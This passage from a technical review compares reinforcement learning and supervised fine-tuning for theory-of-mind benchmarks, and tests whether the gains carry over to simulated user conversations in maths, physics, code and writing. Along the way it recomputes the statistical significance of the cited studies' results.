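Zhong and colleagues compared RL and SFT on datasets that had passed their check for shortcuts. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 2,800 OpenToM questions or 2,500 ToMATO questions, and a related model that accepts video on the MMToM and MuMA-ToM datasets. RL again used GRPO, with a reward of 1 for the correct format and 1 for the correct answer. SFT trained the model on the answers alone. For the text datasets, they also ran a version of RL in which the model had to answer immediately, without reasoning first.

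| Test | Untrained | SFT | RL without reasoning | RL with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenToM | 46.4% | 83.1% | 78.7% | 89.1% |
| ToMATO | 67.5% | 87.9% | 87.1% | 90.0% |
| MMToM | 45.0% | 74.3% | | 83.3% |
| MuMA-ToM | 43.3% | 75.2% | | 81.1% |

The paper's abstract reports that RL with reasoning beats SFT by 6%, which matches the OpenToM result, and by 7% on the video datasets. Elsewhere, the paper reports a lead of 10.55 points on video, but the published scores imply 7.45 points. The abstract also reports that RL with reasoning beats RL without it by an average of 7%.

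OpenToM's test set had 1,200 questions, 300 in each of four categories, which gives the 6-point lead an unpaired z-score of 4.3. The ToMATO percentages imply about 2,160 questions, which makes the 2.1-point lead only just significant (z = 2.2). The paper doesn't give the size of the video tests, but the leads there would be significant with at least 160 questions for MMToM and 380 for MuMA-ToM. All these scores are averages over three training runs, and the paper doesn't report how much the runs varied.

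On OpenToM, RL and supervised fine-tuning tied on first-order questions. RL led by 10.3 points on second-order questions and by 11 points on questions about a character's attitude. RL without reasoning scored 36% on the attitude questions, the same as the untrained model. GRPO may have had no training signal there, because if a model answers immediately and gives the same answer eight times, every advantage is zero. Writing some reasoning first makes the answers more varied, so some can receive higher rewards than others.

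The advantage of RL was larger when the test differed from the training data:

| Training and test | Untrained | SFT | RL with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order OpenToM questions, then second-order ones | 45.7% | 65.3% | 74.3% |
| OpenToM, then the same kind of story in a hospital, museum or airport | 46.3% | 76.0% | 88.2% |
| OpenToM, then stories altered to reverse the answer | 46.0% | 66.0% | 81.2% |
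| ToMATO, then conversations altered to reverse the answer | 68.0% | 73.8% | 85.3% |
| OpenToM, then ToMATO | 67.5% | 56.8% | 70.4% |
| OpenToM, then ExploreToM | 62.0% | 63.5% | 71.0% |

On the altered OpenToM stories, reinforcement learning's 15-point lead over SFT would have a z-score above 4 even with 300 questions. The 2.9-point gain in transfer from OpenToM to ToMATO is much less certain (z = 2.1). Other researchers are less optimistic about such transfer, including Sarangi and Salam (2026), in *Can Small LLMs Learn a Robust Theory of Mind via RLVR?*, and Hou, Huang and colleagues, in *ToM-Synth*.

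Zhong and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning itself was useful. They removed the final answers from the trained model's reasoning and gave the rest to the untrained model, which scored 74.7% on OpenToM, up from 46.4% without it. This test has the same weakness as the similar one with GPT-4o-mini, since the reasoning may still reveal the answer.

### Why the studies disagree

Zhong and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and those of Lu and colleagues to shortcuts in the data. If a simple rule solves most questions, a model gains nothing by reasoning. Their experiment on ExploreToM is consistent with this explanation. The 7B model scored 95.8% on ExploreToM after SFT, 94.3% after RL with reasoning, and 96.1% after RL without it. Both versions of RL also lowered the model's Hi-ToM score about as much as SFT had. AI judges rated the logic of the RL model's reasoning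 1.0 out of 10, compared with 4.5 before training.

This is good evidence that ExploreToM gives a model little incentive to reason well. It's weaker evidence for Zhong and colleagues' claim that shortcuts reverse the ranking of the methods. The difference of 1.5 points between SFT and RL with reasoning would not be significant on a test of about 1,000 questions, and scores this close to 100% leave little room for the methods to differ.

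Learning rates may also explain why the studies disagree. Lu and colleagues used a rate 20 times as high for SFT as for RL, and Zhong and colleagues did the reverse. In both studies, the method with the higher rate did better. Oh and colleagues used the same rate for both methods, and SFT on answers tied with free-form GRPO. This doesn't prove that the rates decided the results, because the best rate can differ between methods. To rule out this explanation, researchers would need to find the best rate for each method separately, on the same stories and with several seeds.

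Even a fair comparison of these versions would mix the effect of the training method with the effect of written reasoning, because the RL models reason in writing and the SFT models don't. Zhong and colleagues' results suggest that the written reasoning matters more. Without it, RL scored 4.4 points below SFT on OpenToM and 0.8 points below on ToMATO. No comparison yet includes SFT on complete, correct reasoning. Zhong and colleagues left it out because such reasoning is expensive to collect, and Oh and colleagues' short rules are a poor substitute. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* argues that SFT can match or beat RL on new tasks when the training data are suitable, but nobody has yet tested that properly on theory of mind.

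## Whether reinforcement learning on some tests carries over to others

Reinforcement learning raises scores on the kind of question it trains on, but its effect on other tests is less clear. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, training on OpenToM improved a model's ExploreToM score, while training on ExploreToM lowered its Hi-ToM score. Sarangi and Salam (2025) studied the question more systematically in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on each of the seven possible combinations of Hi-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM, then tested every model on twelve tasks.

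### Seven combinations of training data

Each dataset supplied 900 training questions. The training method, REINFORCE++, is closely related to GRPO and compares each answer's reward with the average for the whole training batch. A correct answer earned 1 point and the right format earned 0.1. Sarangi and Salam also tried to discourage shortcuts. For example, they mixed true-belief and factual questions with FANToM's false-belief ones so that a model could not score well by always assuming that a character was ignorant.

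The training data excluded all of OpenToM, Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions, and the FANToM questions that ask for a list of people. In the table, an asterisk marks a dataset that the model trained on.

| Trained on | Hi-ToM | FANToM | ExploreToM | OpenToM | FANToM lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, plain prompt | 40.6% | 20.5% | 60.5% | 55.3% | 29.6% |
| Nothing, chain of thought | 44.4% | 27.0% | 57.5% | 59.2% | 43.0% |
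| Hi-ToM | 82.9%* | 18.5% | 56.9% | 59.9% | 45.8% |
| FANToM | 41.7% | 91.5%* | 54.4% | 59.9% | 40.9% |
| ExploreToM | 37.1% | 14.5% | 85.1%* | 60.0% | 43.2% |
| Hi-ToM and FANToM | 71.7%* | 93.0%* | 59.5% | 61.8% | 44.0% |
| Hi-ToM and ExploreToM | 81.2%* | 24.0% | 83.2%* | 61.2% | 45.9% |
| FANToM and ExploreToM | 42.5% | 91.0%* | 79.0%* | 56.9% | 43.6% |
| All three | 81.2%* | 92.0%* | 81.1%* | 59.4% | 41.8% |

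The trained models reason before answering, so the fair baseline is the untrained model with a chain-of-thought prompt. Compared with that baseline, training on Hi-ToM alone raised the Hi-ToM score by 38.5 points, and training on FANToM alone raised the FANToM score by 64.5 points. Judging from the percentages, there were about 480 Hi-ToM questions and 200 FANToM questions, which gives z-scores of about 13 and 17 for these gains. The 38.5-point gain includes the held-out fourth-order questions, and the gain on the three orders used in training was 31 points.

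### Little or no gain on the held-out tests

The seven models scored between 56.9% and 61.8% on OpenToM, compared with 59.2% for the baseline. With about 600 questions, the unpaired standard error of a difference is 2.8 points, so neither the best model's gain of 2.6 points (z = 0.9) nor the worst model's loss of 2.3 points (z = −0.8) is statistically significant. Compared with the plain prompt, the best model's gain would have been 6.5 points (z = 2.3), which could have been mistaken for transfer.

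The tests could still have missed a small transfer effect. To have an 80% chance of being detected in a single model, the true gain had to be about 8 points, or 5.6 in a paired test. The average over all seven models, which is more informative, was 0.7 points above the baseline, with a standard error of at most about 2 points by Wang's rule for paired comparisons. An average gain of more than 5 points is therefore unlikely, but one of 2 or 3 points is quite possible.

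On the FANToM lists, the best model scored 45.9%, against 43.0% for the baseline, a gain that would not be significant even with 1,000 questions. The changes were larger within each of the two kinds of list. For the first kind, the model has to list who could answer a question about a fact, and for the second, who knows the fact. All four models trained on FANToM did worse than the baseline on the first kind and better on the second. The model trained on all three datasets fell from 48.0% to 34.8% on the first and rose from 38.0% to 48.8% on the second. With 250 questions of each kind, these changes would have z-scores of −3.0 and 2.4. Anyone who knows the fact can answer the question, so a model that had learned to track who knows what should have improved on both.

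Training on one dataset also tended to lower scores on the other two. Eight of the nine such scores were below the baseline, but these comparisons are not independent because they share three baseline scores. The largest drop was on FANToM, from 27.0% to 14.5% after training on ExploreToM alone (z = −3.1). Guessing on these two-option questions would score 50%, so before training, the model already tended to choose the answer that ignores what the character missed, and training on ExploreToM strengthened that tendency.

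The same model's Hi-ToM score fell by 7.3 points. Zhong and colleagues trained the same version of Qwen with RL on ExploreToM and found a drop of 8.3 points. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because two separate teams measured nearly the same loss.

### The inverted difficulty curve

After RL on first- to third-order questions, Qwen2.5-7B's score on Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions, which it had never trained on, rose from 34.2% to 94.2%. Its score on first-order questions, the ones closest to the Sally-Anne test, rose from 65.8% to 73.3%, a gain of 7.5 points that is not statistically significant (z = 1.3). The trained model scored 21 points higher on fourth-order questions than on first-order ones, a statistically significant difference (z = 4.6), even though deeper nesting normally makes a question harder.

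Sarangi and Salam also trained models on other selections of orders, each time with 900 questions. The percentages imply 120 test questions per order.

| Orders used in training | First order | Second order | Third order | Fourth order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 48.3% | 29.2% | 34.2% |
| First | 75.0% | 56.7% | 38.3% | 27.5% |
| Second | 41.7% | 67.5% | 76.7% | 70.8% |
| Third | 43.3% | 59.2% | 70.0% | 72.5% |
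| Fourth | 35.0% | 52.5% | 73.3% | 85.8% |
| First and second | 75.8% | 75.8% | 68.9% | 62.5% |
| First to third | 73.3% | 77.5% | 86.7% | 94.2% |
| First to fourth | 63.3% | 71.7% | 85.8% | 94.2% |

They conclude that the models exploited regularities in Hi-ToM's templates that become more useful as the order rises. They do not identify the regularities, but the models may have learned to answer with the object's location when the first character left, whoever the question names. This shortcut could also explain Lu and colleagues' high fourth-order scores. In a simple story, it gives the right answer whenever that character is among those named. If the names are chosen at random from the five characters, that happens in 20% of first-order questions, 40% of second-order, 60% of third-order and 80% of fourth-order.

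The rule would also sometimes be right by coincidence. If that happened in a quarter of the remaining cases, the rule would score 40%, 55%, 70% and 85% on the four orders. The model trained only on fourth-order questions scored 35.0%, 52.5%, 73.3% and 85.8%. This rough calculation ignores the deceptive claims in half of the stories, and a good fit doesn't prove that the model used this rule. But a model that had learned to work out nested beliefs should not have lost 31 points on the simplest ones (z = −5.0).

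The inverted curve alone is weaker evidence. These fourth-order questions might also be easy for a model that tracked everyone's beliefs correctly, because their answers usually depend only on the first departure. The model trained on orders one to three also did much better on first-order questions than the simple rule would. It may have learned a partly valid method that works best when a question names many people.

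### Seven more correct answers about videos

Other researchers report that RL does carry over. In *Reality vs Counterfactual*, Hou, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts video, on 872 questions from EgoToM, which uses first-person videos of everyday activities. The questions ask about the goal, belief or next action of the person doing the activity.

The training used GRPO with an added bonus meant to make the model attend to the order of events. The model answered each question with the video frames in order and again with them shuffled. Correct answers earned the bonus if the share of correct answers with ordered frames was more than 0.8 times the share with shuffled frames. The model could therefore earn the bonus even if frame order made no difference to its accuracy.

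On 150 other EgoToM questions, accuracy rose from 54.7% to 84.7% with the bonus and to 82.7% with ordinary GRPO, so the bonus added little there. Humans scored 83.3%. On 120 held-out questions from another set of first-person videos, EgoTaskQA, accuracy rose from 51.7% to 57.5% with the bonus and to 52.5% with ordinary GRPO.

The 30-point gain on EgoToM is clearly significant (z = 6.0). The 5.8-point gain on EgoTaskQA represents seven more correct answers, compared with one more for ordinary GRPO. The seven answers give an unpaired z-score of 0.9, the same as for the best OpenToM result in Sarangi and Salam's experiment. The statistical evidence for transfer is about equally weak in both experiments, although Sarangi and Salam described their result as a failure to generalise and the other team described its result as an improvement.

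### Training on more varied questions

An earlier text experiment, *TimeHC-RL* (Hou, Gao and colleagues, 2025), used much broader training data. It trained a 7B version of Qwen2.5 on about 7,600 questions from ToMi, Hi-ToM, ExploreToM, ToMBench and SocialIQA, a test of everyday social judgment. The model could answer at once, comment briefly on the situation first, or reason at length. It also received a similar bonus for event order.

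The model's average on held-out tests rose from 55% to 65% in the paper's detailed results, though its text gives the gain as 7 points. Ordinary RL on the same data raised the average by 3 points. Most of the evidence comes from SimpleToM's behaviour questions, where accuracy rose from 17% to 35% on 120 questions (z = 3.2), still well below the 50% expected from guessing. The gains on OpenToM and ToMATO, of 4 to 12 points, were measured on only 135 questions in total.

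Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026) report the largest transfer so far in *Social-R1*. They trained the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3 on 700 new questions about beliefs, desires, emotions, intentions, knowledge and non-literal remarks, which people wrote to keep models from relying on shortcuts. One version of the training rewarded only the format and the correct answer. The full version also rewarded reasoning that moved in stages from social cues to an answer, stayed true to the story and avoided repetition.

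The table shows six held-out tests. Each cell gives the score before training, after training with the simpler reward, and after the full training.

| Held-out test | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleToM | 54.1%, 89.6%, 92.9% | 61.8%, 94.3%, 96.8% |
| Hi-ToM | 56.2%, 52.8%, 65.8% | 55.0%, 62.3%, 70.8% |
| EmoBench (emotions) | 53.1%, 64.2%, 68.0% | 59.2%, 69.7%, 70.1% |
| MotiveBench (motives) | 84.4%, 85.3%, 85.0% | 68.8%, 88.9%, 87.6% |
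| TactfulToM (white lies) | 45.8%, 42.7%, 49.4% | 46.6%, 48.6%, 50.8% |
| SocialIQA | 74.5%, 73.2%, 75.1% | 77.3%, 77.7%, 77.5% |

The gains on SimpleToM are much too large to be due to chance, but they may not reflect better theory of mind. A model can do well on this test by always assuming that the person is unaware and calling every action reasonable. After full training, the 4B model judged 100% of the actions correctly, up from 22.1%, but its accuracy on whether the person was aware of the fact fell from 90.3% to 86.5%. In 13.5% of the stories, it therefore judged the action correctly despite being wrong about what the person knew.

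Hi-ToM provides better evidence of transfer. The 8B model's gain of 15.8 points has a z-score of 5.7, or about 3.9 if questions about the same story have a correlation of 0.3. The training questions included some about hidden moves and second-order beliefs, but none came from Hi-ToM's generator. Some of the gain may come from shorter and less repetitive reasoning. When Wu and colleagues removed the reward for avoiding repetition and excessive length, the 8B model's reasoning became about 250% longer and its Hi-ToM score was only 62.7%.

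*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that reasoning models score higher on theory-of-mind tests when the length of their reasoning is limited, and that they generally do no better than versions without extended reasoning. Qwen3-8B fits this pattern. Before any further training, it scored 79.3% on MotiveBench with reasoning off and 68.8% with reasoning on. Measured against the higher score, the full training gained 8 points instead of 19.

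The new training questions are also uneven in quality. In one story, Isabella loves rainforests and her mother prefers museums. Isabella invites Ethan on a trip, and the answer marked correct is a museum tour. Many readers would choose the rainforest, as DeepSeek-R1 did.

### What separates the studies

Model size can't be the main difference, because Sarangi and Salam's model was nearly as large as the 8B model that improved on Hi-ToM. Size may still matter when the training set is the same. With the simpler reward, Wu and colleagues' 4B model gained an average of 0.8 points on the five held-out tests other than SimpleToM, while their 8B model gained 8.1. But the 8B model's average gain is only 5.6 points when measured against the 8B model with reasoning switched off, and this comparison of sizes involves only two models.

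Breadth of training data is a more promising explanation. Adding datasets did not help in Sarangi and Salam's experiment, where the model trained on all three scored 59.4% on OpenToM, but all three are mainly about who knows what. The studies with larger gains also trained on questions about emotions, desires and social situations. They differ in other ways too, including the starting model, the reward and the number of questions, so they do not isolate the effect of breadth. Breadth is not always necessary, since Zhong and colleagues' model gained 9 points on ExploreToM after training only on OpenToM. Sarangi and Salam trained the same starting model on ExploreToM and found a gain of 0.8 points on OpenToM. Zhong and colleagues used about three times as many questions and a learning rate 40 times as high.

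The effect of a held-out test's similarity to the training data is clearest within a single experiment. Sarangi and Salam's model gained 60 points on fourth-order Hi-ToM questions, which use the same templates and answer format as its training questions. Its average score barely changed on the FANToM lists, which use the same kind of conversation as the training questions but a different answer format. Hou and colleagues' text experiment showed a similar pattern. Its clearest held-out gain was on SimpleToM, which presents a situation, a question and a choice of answers, as do two of the five training datasets.

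To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to train one copy of a model on narrow data and another on broad data, with the same number of questions, and test both on similar and unfamiliar formats. They would also need larger held-out tests. At an accuracy of about 60%, detecting a 3-point gain with 80% power takes about 4,200 questions in an unpaired comparison, or about 2,100 in a paired one by Wang's rule. OpenToM has enough questions for either comparison.

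## Helping users with mathematics, physics, writing and code

People who ask a chatbot for help with an equation or a piece of code often leave out something the model needs to know. Gong and colleagues tested whether methods that raise theory-of-mind scores also make a model better at helping users. They applied four methods to GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B and tested the models in simulated conversations on nine tasks. Seven of the tasks have a right answer or a measurable target. These cover five school and college subjects, writing code and editing a document. The other two tasks involve emotional support.

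There are reasons to expect some benefit. Gong and colleagues cite research finding that members' social sensitivity predicted a human group's performance better than their individual IQs did. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) provides more direct evidence. In this study, people chatted with GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B to answer questions from the knowledge test MMLU. In more than 300 conversations, the person ended with a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o always got right on its own. GPT-4o had given the right answer in only 36% of these conversations. A main cause was that people asked a related but different question, often leaving out a crucial detail.

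One question, for example, is which of four numbers would not round to 500. Someone might type only "how do you round to the nearest hundred?" and get a correct explanation that doesn't answer the question. A model that worked out what the person was trying to do could ask for the four numbers.

### Four methods rewritten for conversation

Three of the four methods come from earlier experiments: SimToM's perspective-taking prompt, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on ExploreToM's stories, and Lu and colleagues' reinforcement learning (RL) on Hi-ToM and ExploreToM. The fourth is a prompt called foresee and reflect, which in its original form has the model predict how a story might continue and then use those predictions to choose an action. GPT-4o has no RL version because outsiders can fine-tune it only in limited ways, so there are seven modified models, four based on Llama and three on GPT-4o.

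All four methods were designed for questions about other people, so Gong and colleagues adapted them to a model that is itself part of the conversation. In their foresee-and-reflect prompt, they tell the model to work out what the user needs but hasn't said, predict follow-up questions, and decide what extra information to include. In the perspective-taking prompt ("PT" in the paper's tables), they tell it to estimate how much the user knows, what they want to achieve and what information they lack, and to fit the answer to that.

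The new perspective-taking prompt has little in common with SimToM. It is a single prompt with no filtering step, and it includes an instruction that the model not show its thinking. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B have no hidden reasoning, so this instruction leaves them unable to write out an analysis of the user before they answer.

For the two training methods, Gong and colleagues replaced the main character's name in each story with "I" but kept the format of a story followed by a question. The substitution was rough, and one training question begins "In which room does I think that Liam will search". The paper lists 1,200 first-person ExploreToM examples, while Sclar and colleagues trained their model on 79,700 of the original examples.

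### Small gains on the stories themselves

Gong and colleagues tested the adapted methods on first-person versions of Hi-ToM (1,200 questions) and ToMi (5,994 questions) before turning to conversations. They concluded that the methods still improved theory-of-mind scores, but their results only partly support this.

On Hi-ToM, Llama scored 33.5% unaided and gained 5.3 points with foresee and reflect, 4.0 with perspective taking and 4.6 with SFT. The unpaired z-scores are between 2.0 and 2.7, but they would fall below 1.96 if answers about the same story had a correlation of 0.3. GPT-4o scored 49.0% unaided and gained 1.7 to 3.0 points, with z-scores of at most 1.5. A paired test might find some of these gains significant.

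On ToMi, the perspective-taking prompt lowered Llama's score from 60.5% to 58.0% (z = −2.9) and GPT-4o's from 74.3% to 73.4% (z = −1.1). RL produced the only large improvement, raising Llama's ToMi score by 20 points to 80.6%. The paper omits RL's Hi-ToM result because the training data included Hi-ToM stories.

The study tests whether gains on stories carry over to conversations, but six of the seven modified models had small or uncertain gains on stories, so only Llama with RL provides a strong test of transfer. The SFT version gained far less than the original ExploreToM-8B, which improved by 29 points on ordinary Hi-ToM from the same starting model.

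### Five subjects with a simulated user

ChatBench has 396 questions: 95 each in elementary and high school mathematics, 38 in college mathematics, and 84 each in physics and moral judgment. The moral questions describe a narrator's actions and ask whether they were clearly wrong. Real people held the conversations in the original study, but Gong and colleagues used a simulated user, a language model that receives the question, chats with the model being tested and then picks an answer. The score is the percentage of conversations that end with the right answer.

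The table shows the scores of the two unmodified models, with the changes in percentage points below them.

| Model | Overall | Elementary maths | High school maths | College maths | Physics | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.38% | 85.16% | 64.59% | 44.47% | 74.76% | 72.26% |
| with foresee and reflect | −0.40 | +1.37 | −0.27 | +2.37 | +0.48 | −4.64 |
| with perspective taking | −1.53 | −1.37 | −1.22 | −1.31 | −0.71 | −2.98 |
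| with SFT | −1.76 | −2.11 | −1.96 | +3.69 | −6.55 | +1.19 |
| with RL | −0.57 | +0.63 | −3.12 | −1.05 | +1.67 | −1.07 |
| GPT-4o | 83.18% | 93.16% | 80.32% | 69.21% | 88.45% | 76.19% |
| with foresee and reflect | +0.25 | −1.58 | −0.43 | +0.26 | −0.95 | +4.29 |
| with perspective taking | −0.55 | −1.16 | −1.79 | −2.10 | −0.95 | +2.62 |
| with SFT | +0.13 | +0.42 | −1.27 | +1.32 | −1.78 | +2.74 |

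Overall changes ranged from a gain of 0.25 points to a loss of 1.76. Llama with RL, which had gained 20 points on ToMi, lost 0.57. Changes in individual subjects were larger and went in both directions. SFT raised Llama's score by 3.69 points in college mathematics and lowered it by 6.55 in physics.

Gong and colleagues describe the methods' effects as volatile and hard to predict. They single out the moral questions as a promising area because all three versions of GPT-4o improved there, by 2.6 to 4.3 points. But scores would vary across subjects even if the methods had no effect, so the first step is to work out how much variation to expect from chance.

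### How much movement chance would produce

The average of the subject scores, weighted by number of questions, matches the overall scores, so Gong and colleagues evidently used all 396 questions. Each of the 38 college mathematics questions is therefore worth 2.63 points, and Llama's gain of 3.69 points amounts to 1.4 questions. The loss in physics amounts to 5.5 questions out of 84.

Each score is an average over several conversations, so it can include fractions of a question. Nearly all the subject scores correspond to a whole number of tenths of a question, which suggests ten conversations per question, the same number Chang and colleagues used in their own simulations. An average of ten conversations varies less than a single answer, so the usual formula overestimates the standard error here.

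The exact reduction depends on how much of the variance comes from differences between questions, and how much from random variation between conversations about the same question. The paper doesn't report this split. Suppose the shares are one third and two thirds, as in Miller's example of a model whose chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Averaging ten conversations then leaves

$$\frac{1}{3} + \frac{2/3}{10} = 0.4$$

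of the variance. For two versions of a model with accuracy near $p$ on $n$ questions, the unpaired standard error of the difference is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.4\,p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For Llama in college mathematics, this is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.445 \times 0.555/38}$, or 7.2 points.

A paired comparison would be more precise. In the most favourable case, the method changes the chance of success by the same amount on every question. The differences between questions then cancel out, leaving only the variation between conversations:

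$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{lowest}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times \frac{2/3}{10}\,p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

This gives 2.9 points for college mathematics. The standard error of a real paired test would lie between the two figures. The table gives both figures for Llama, next to the largest change any of the four methods produced.

| Subject | Value of one question | Largest change | Standard error, unpaired | Standard error, lowest |
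|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | 1.1 points | −2.11 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| High school maths | 1.1 points | −3.12 | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| College maths | 2.6 points | +3.69 | 7.2 | 2.9 |
| Moral questions | 1.2 points | −4.64 | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| Physics | 1.2 points | −6.55 | 4.2 | 1.7 |
| Overall | 0.3 points | −1.76 | 2.0 | 0.8 |

Even with the lower standard error, neither the gain in college mathematics (z = 1.3) nor the largest changes in the other two mathematics subjects are significant. The loss on the moral questions has a z-score of −1.1 with the unpaired standard error and −2.6 with the lowest one. For the loss in physics, the z-scores are −1.5 and −3.8. Those two losses might be real, but the published scores aren't enough to tell.

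The same calculation can test for volatility by checking whether SFT could have had the same effect on Llama in all five subjects. A single effect could easily explain the five changes with the unpaired standard errors (p = 0.68, chi-square test), but probably not with the lowest ones (p = 0.008). Llama after SFT was the most uneven of the seven modified models, so the second p-value also exaggerates the evidence. Real differences between subjects are possible, but these data don't establish them.

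GPT-4o's three gains on the moral questions are not independent, because all three are measured against the same score for the unmodified GPT-4o. If that score was 3 points too low by chance, all three methods would look 3 points better than they are. The largest gain, 4.29 points, has an unpaired standard error of about 4.2. The unmodified GPT-4o led the much smaller Llama by only 3.9 points on these questions, a difference that is no easier to distinguish from chance.

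Across all subjects, GPT-4o led Llama by 11.8 points (z = 6.5), so the test can detect a large difference in ability. Chang and colleagues found a gap of only 5 to 9 points when real people used the two models.

A real loss could mean that a model had become worse at answering the questions, rather than at understanding users. ChatBench's questions come from MMLU, and ExploreToM-8B lost 2 points on MMLU after similar training, with no user involved. Llama's loss of 1.76 points after SFT is about the same size. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to give the modified models the same questions without a conversation, but Gong and colleagues do not report such a test.

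### What the significance tests compared

For ChatBench, Gong and colleagues used the Mann-Whitney test, which ignores the pairing of questions. For the two emotional-support tasks, they used the paired Wilcoxon signed-rank test on 300 conversations per dataset. They conclude that the methods help with emotional support but not with tasks that have a goal. Some of that difference may come from using a more sensitive test for the emotional-support tasks.

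The Mann-Whitney test also compares ranks instead of averages. Suppose a model answers each of ten questions correctly in 90% of conversations. After training, it answers eight of them correctly every time and the other two only 20% of the time. A randomly chosen question after training then has an 80% chance of scoring higher than one before, so the test would point towards an improvement even though the average fell from 90% to 84%.

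Some of the published tests point the opposite way from the average scores. Llama's elementary mathematics score fell by 2.11 points after SFT, but the p-value is 0.076 for an improvement and 0.925 for a decline. In elementary and high school mathematics, 12 of the 14 tests have this mismatch, compared with 3 of 21 in the other subjects. Skewed scores could explain one such case, but they are not a convincing explanation for so many. For Llama with SFT, the tests lean towards improvement in four of the five subjects but towards a decline overall.

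The most likely explanation is that the paper's table swaps the two directions for elementary and high school mathematics. Correcting this would not make any result significant, because no p-value for those two subjects is below 0.05 in either direction.

The only result with a p-value below 0.05 is Llama's loss in physics after SFT (p = 0.0415). This p-value is one-sided, so it counts only chance results in the direction of a loss. The usual two-sided p-value would be about 0.083. Gong and colleagues made about 40 comparisons on ChatBench and tested each for both an improvement and a decline at the 5% level. If the methods had no effect and the test worked as intended, about four comparisons would have been significant by chance.

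Finding one instead of four is not evidence of anything unusual, because the comparisons overlap and ignoring the pairing makes false positives rarer. Ignoring the pairing also makes real effects harder to detect, so the lack of significant results is weaker evidence against the methods than it would be from a paired test.

The paper sometimes claims significance that its own tests don't support. It calls Llama's overall losses of up to 1.76 points a "significant performance decline", although the one-sided p-value for the largest loss is 0.09. It also describes GPT-4o's gains on the moral questions as significant, but their one-sided p-values are 0.06, 0.20 and 0.20. The summary at the start of the results correctly states that no method produced a statistically significant improvement on any of these tasks.

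### What the simulated user contributes

Gong and colleagues ran their user study only on emotional support, arguing that simulations of tasks with a goal are already known to match real conversations. But when Chang and colleagues had GPT-4o play the user, it at first matched real people poorly. Across questions, the correlation between its accuracy and that of real users was about 0.4. It rarely reproduced human mistakes, so it made the conversations look far more successful than they were.

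Training the simulator on real conversations about 237 of the questions raised the correlation on other questions to 0.63 with GPT-4o as the assistant and 0.65 with Llama, but the simulated accuracy on a single question was still off by 15 to 17 points on average. Some of that error comes from the real scores, which come from only a few people per question. The simulator is good enough to compare models that differ a lot, but a method that helps confused or careless users might show little benefit when tested with a simulated user who is neither.

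Some of the simulated messages resemble those of careless users. One conversation opened with "slapped a bug off", probably part of a question about whether the narrator had done something morally wrong. None of the four versions of GPT-4o raised that possibility. One offered to answer questions about bugs, two gave numbered advice on topics such as bites and repellents, and the fourth asked whether the user needed help identifying the bug or cleaning up.

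Gong and colleagues present a similar case as a success. When a user said only that they had taken photos at an art gallery, the unmodified model invited further questions, while the versions with the two prompts guessed what the user wanted to know. They interpret this as a shift from passive processing to proactive listening. But a guess is useful only if it is right, and a brief question may work better for a message this short.

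### Code and documents

The two remaining tasks come from *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025). In the code task, a simulated user wants a program for a particular job, and the score is the share of final programs that pass a set of checks. In the document task, the user has an existing article in mind and guides the model towards it. The score is BLEU, which measures how many short sequences of words in the final document also appear in the original article. Gong and colleagues used 100 items for each task.

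Most versions did slightly worse than the unmodified models on code. On the 100 problems, the largest reported loss was about 4 points (four fewer working programs), for Llama with SFT, and the only gain was 1 point (one more working program), for Llama with RL. The paper calls the 4-point loss a significant decrease, but Fisher's exact test, which the paper uses, gives a one-sided p-value of 0.31.

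Fisher's test also ignores pairing, but a paired test would not have helped much here. Even if SFT had broken four programs and fixed none, McNemar's test would have given a p-value of 0.125. The unpaired standard error could be as large as 7 points, depending on the pass rate, so this task could reliably detect only very large effects.

On documents, every modified version of Llama scored below the original. RL caused the largest loss, about 2.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100, with a one-sided p-value of 0.067, which implies a standard error of roughly 1.8 points. This loss might have been significant in a paired test, since some articles are much harder to reproduce than others, whichever model is helping. GPT-4o gained slightly with SFT and perspective taking and lost slightly with foresee and reflect.

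### Which gains the results rule out

The overall ChatBench scores put the tightest limits on the possible gains. With the wide, unpaired standard errors, the 95% confidence interval for Llama with RL runs from −4.4 to 3.3 points. A method that raised ToMi accuracy by 20 points therefore raised accuracy in these conversations by no more than about 3. None of the other six intervals extends above 3.5 points. This is reasonably strong evidence against large benefits for users with questions of this kind.

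This experiment would usually have missed a true overall gain of 2 points, so its result is not evidence that the methods make no difference. A gain of that size would be worthwhile for a prompt that costs almost nothing. Detecting it for Llama with 80% power would take about 3,000 questions with the unpaired standard error, or about 500 in the most favourable paired case. MMLU has more than 14,000 questions, which is enough for either.

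The intervals for individual subjects are much wider. The interval for Llama's change in college mathematics after SFT runs from about −10 to 18 points, which is consistent with either a serious loss or a large improvement. The interval for GPT-4o's best result on the moral questions runs from about −4 to 12 points.

These intervals also apply only to the versions tested, because Gong and colleagues report one training run per training method and one wording per prompt.

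### Training on conversations instead of stories

A different kind of training has produced larger gains on the same code and document tasks. Wu and colleagues also started from Llama-3.1-8B, but trained it on conversations with a simulated user instead of stories about other people. They wanted the model to consider how a reply would affect the rest of the conversation, because a direct answer to a vague request may seem helpful at first but lead to the wrong document.

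To judge a reply, their method simulates several ways the conversation could go on from there and averages the results:

$$\text{reward} = \text{average of } \big[\text{task success} - \min(\lambda \times \text{length},\,1) + \text{rating}\big].$$

The first term measures task success against the user's goal, for instance by BLEU. The second penalises long conversations, weighted by $\lambda$, and the third is an AI judge's rating of how engaging the conversation was. A clarifying question gets no reward by itself, but it can get a high one if it leads to a better result later.

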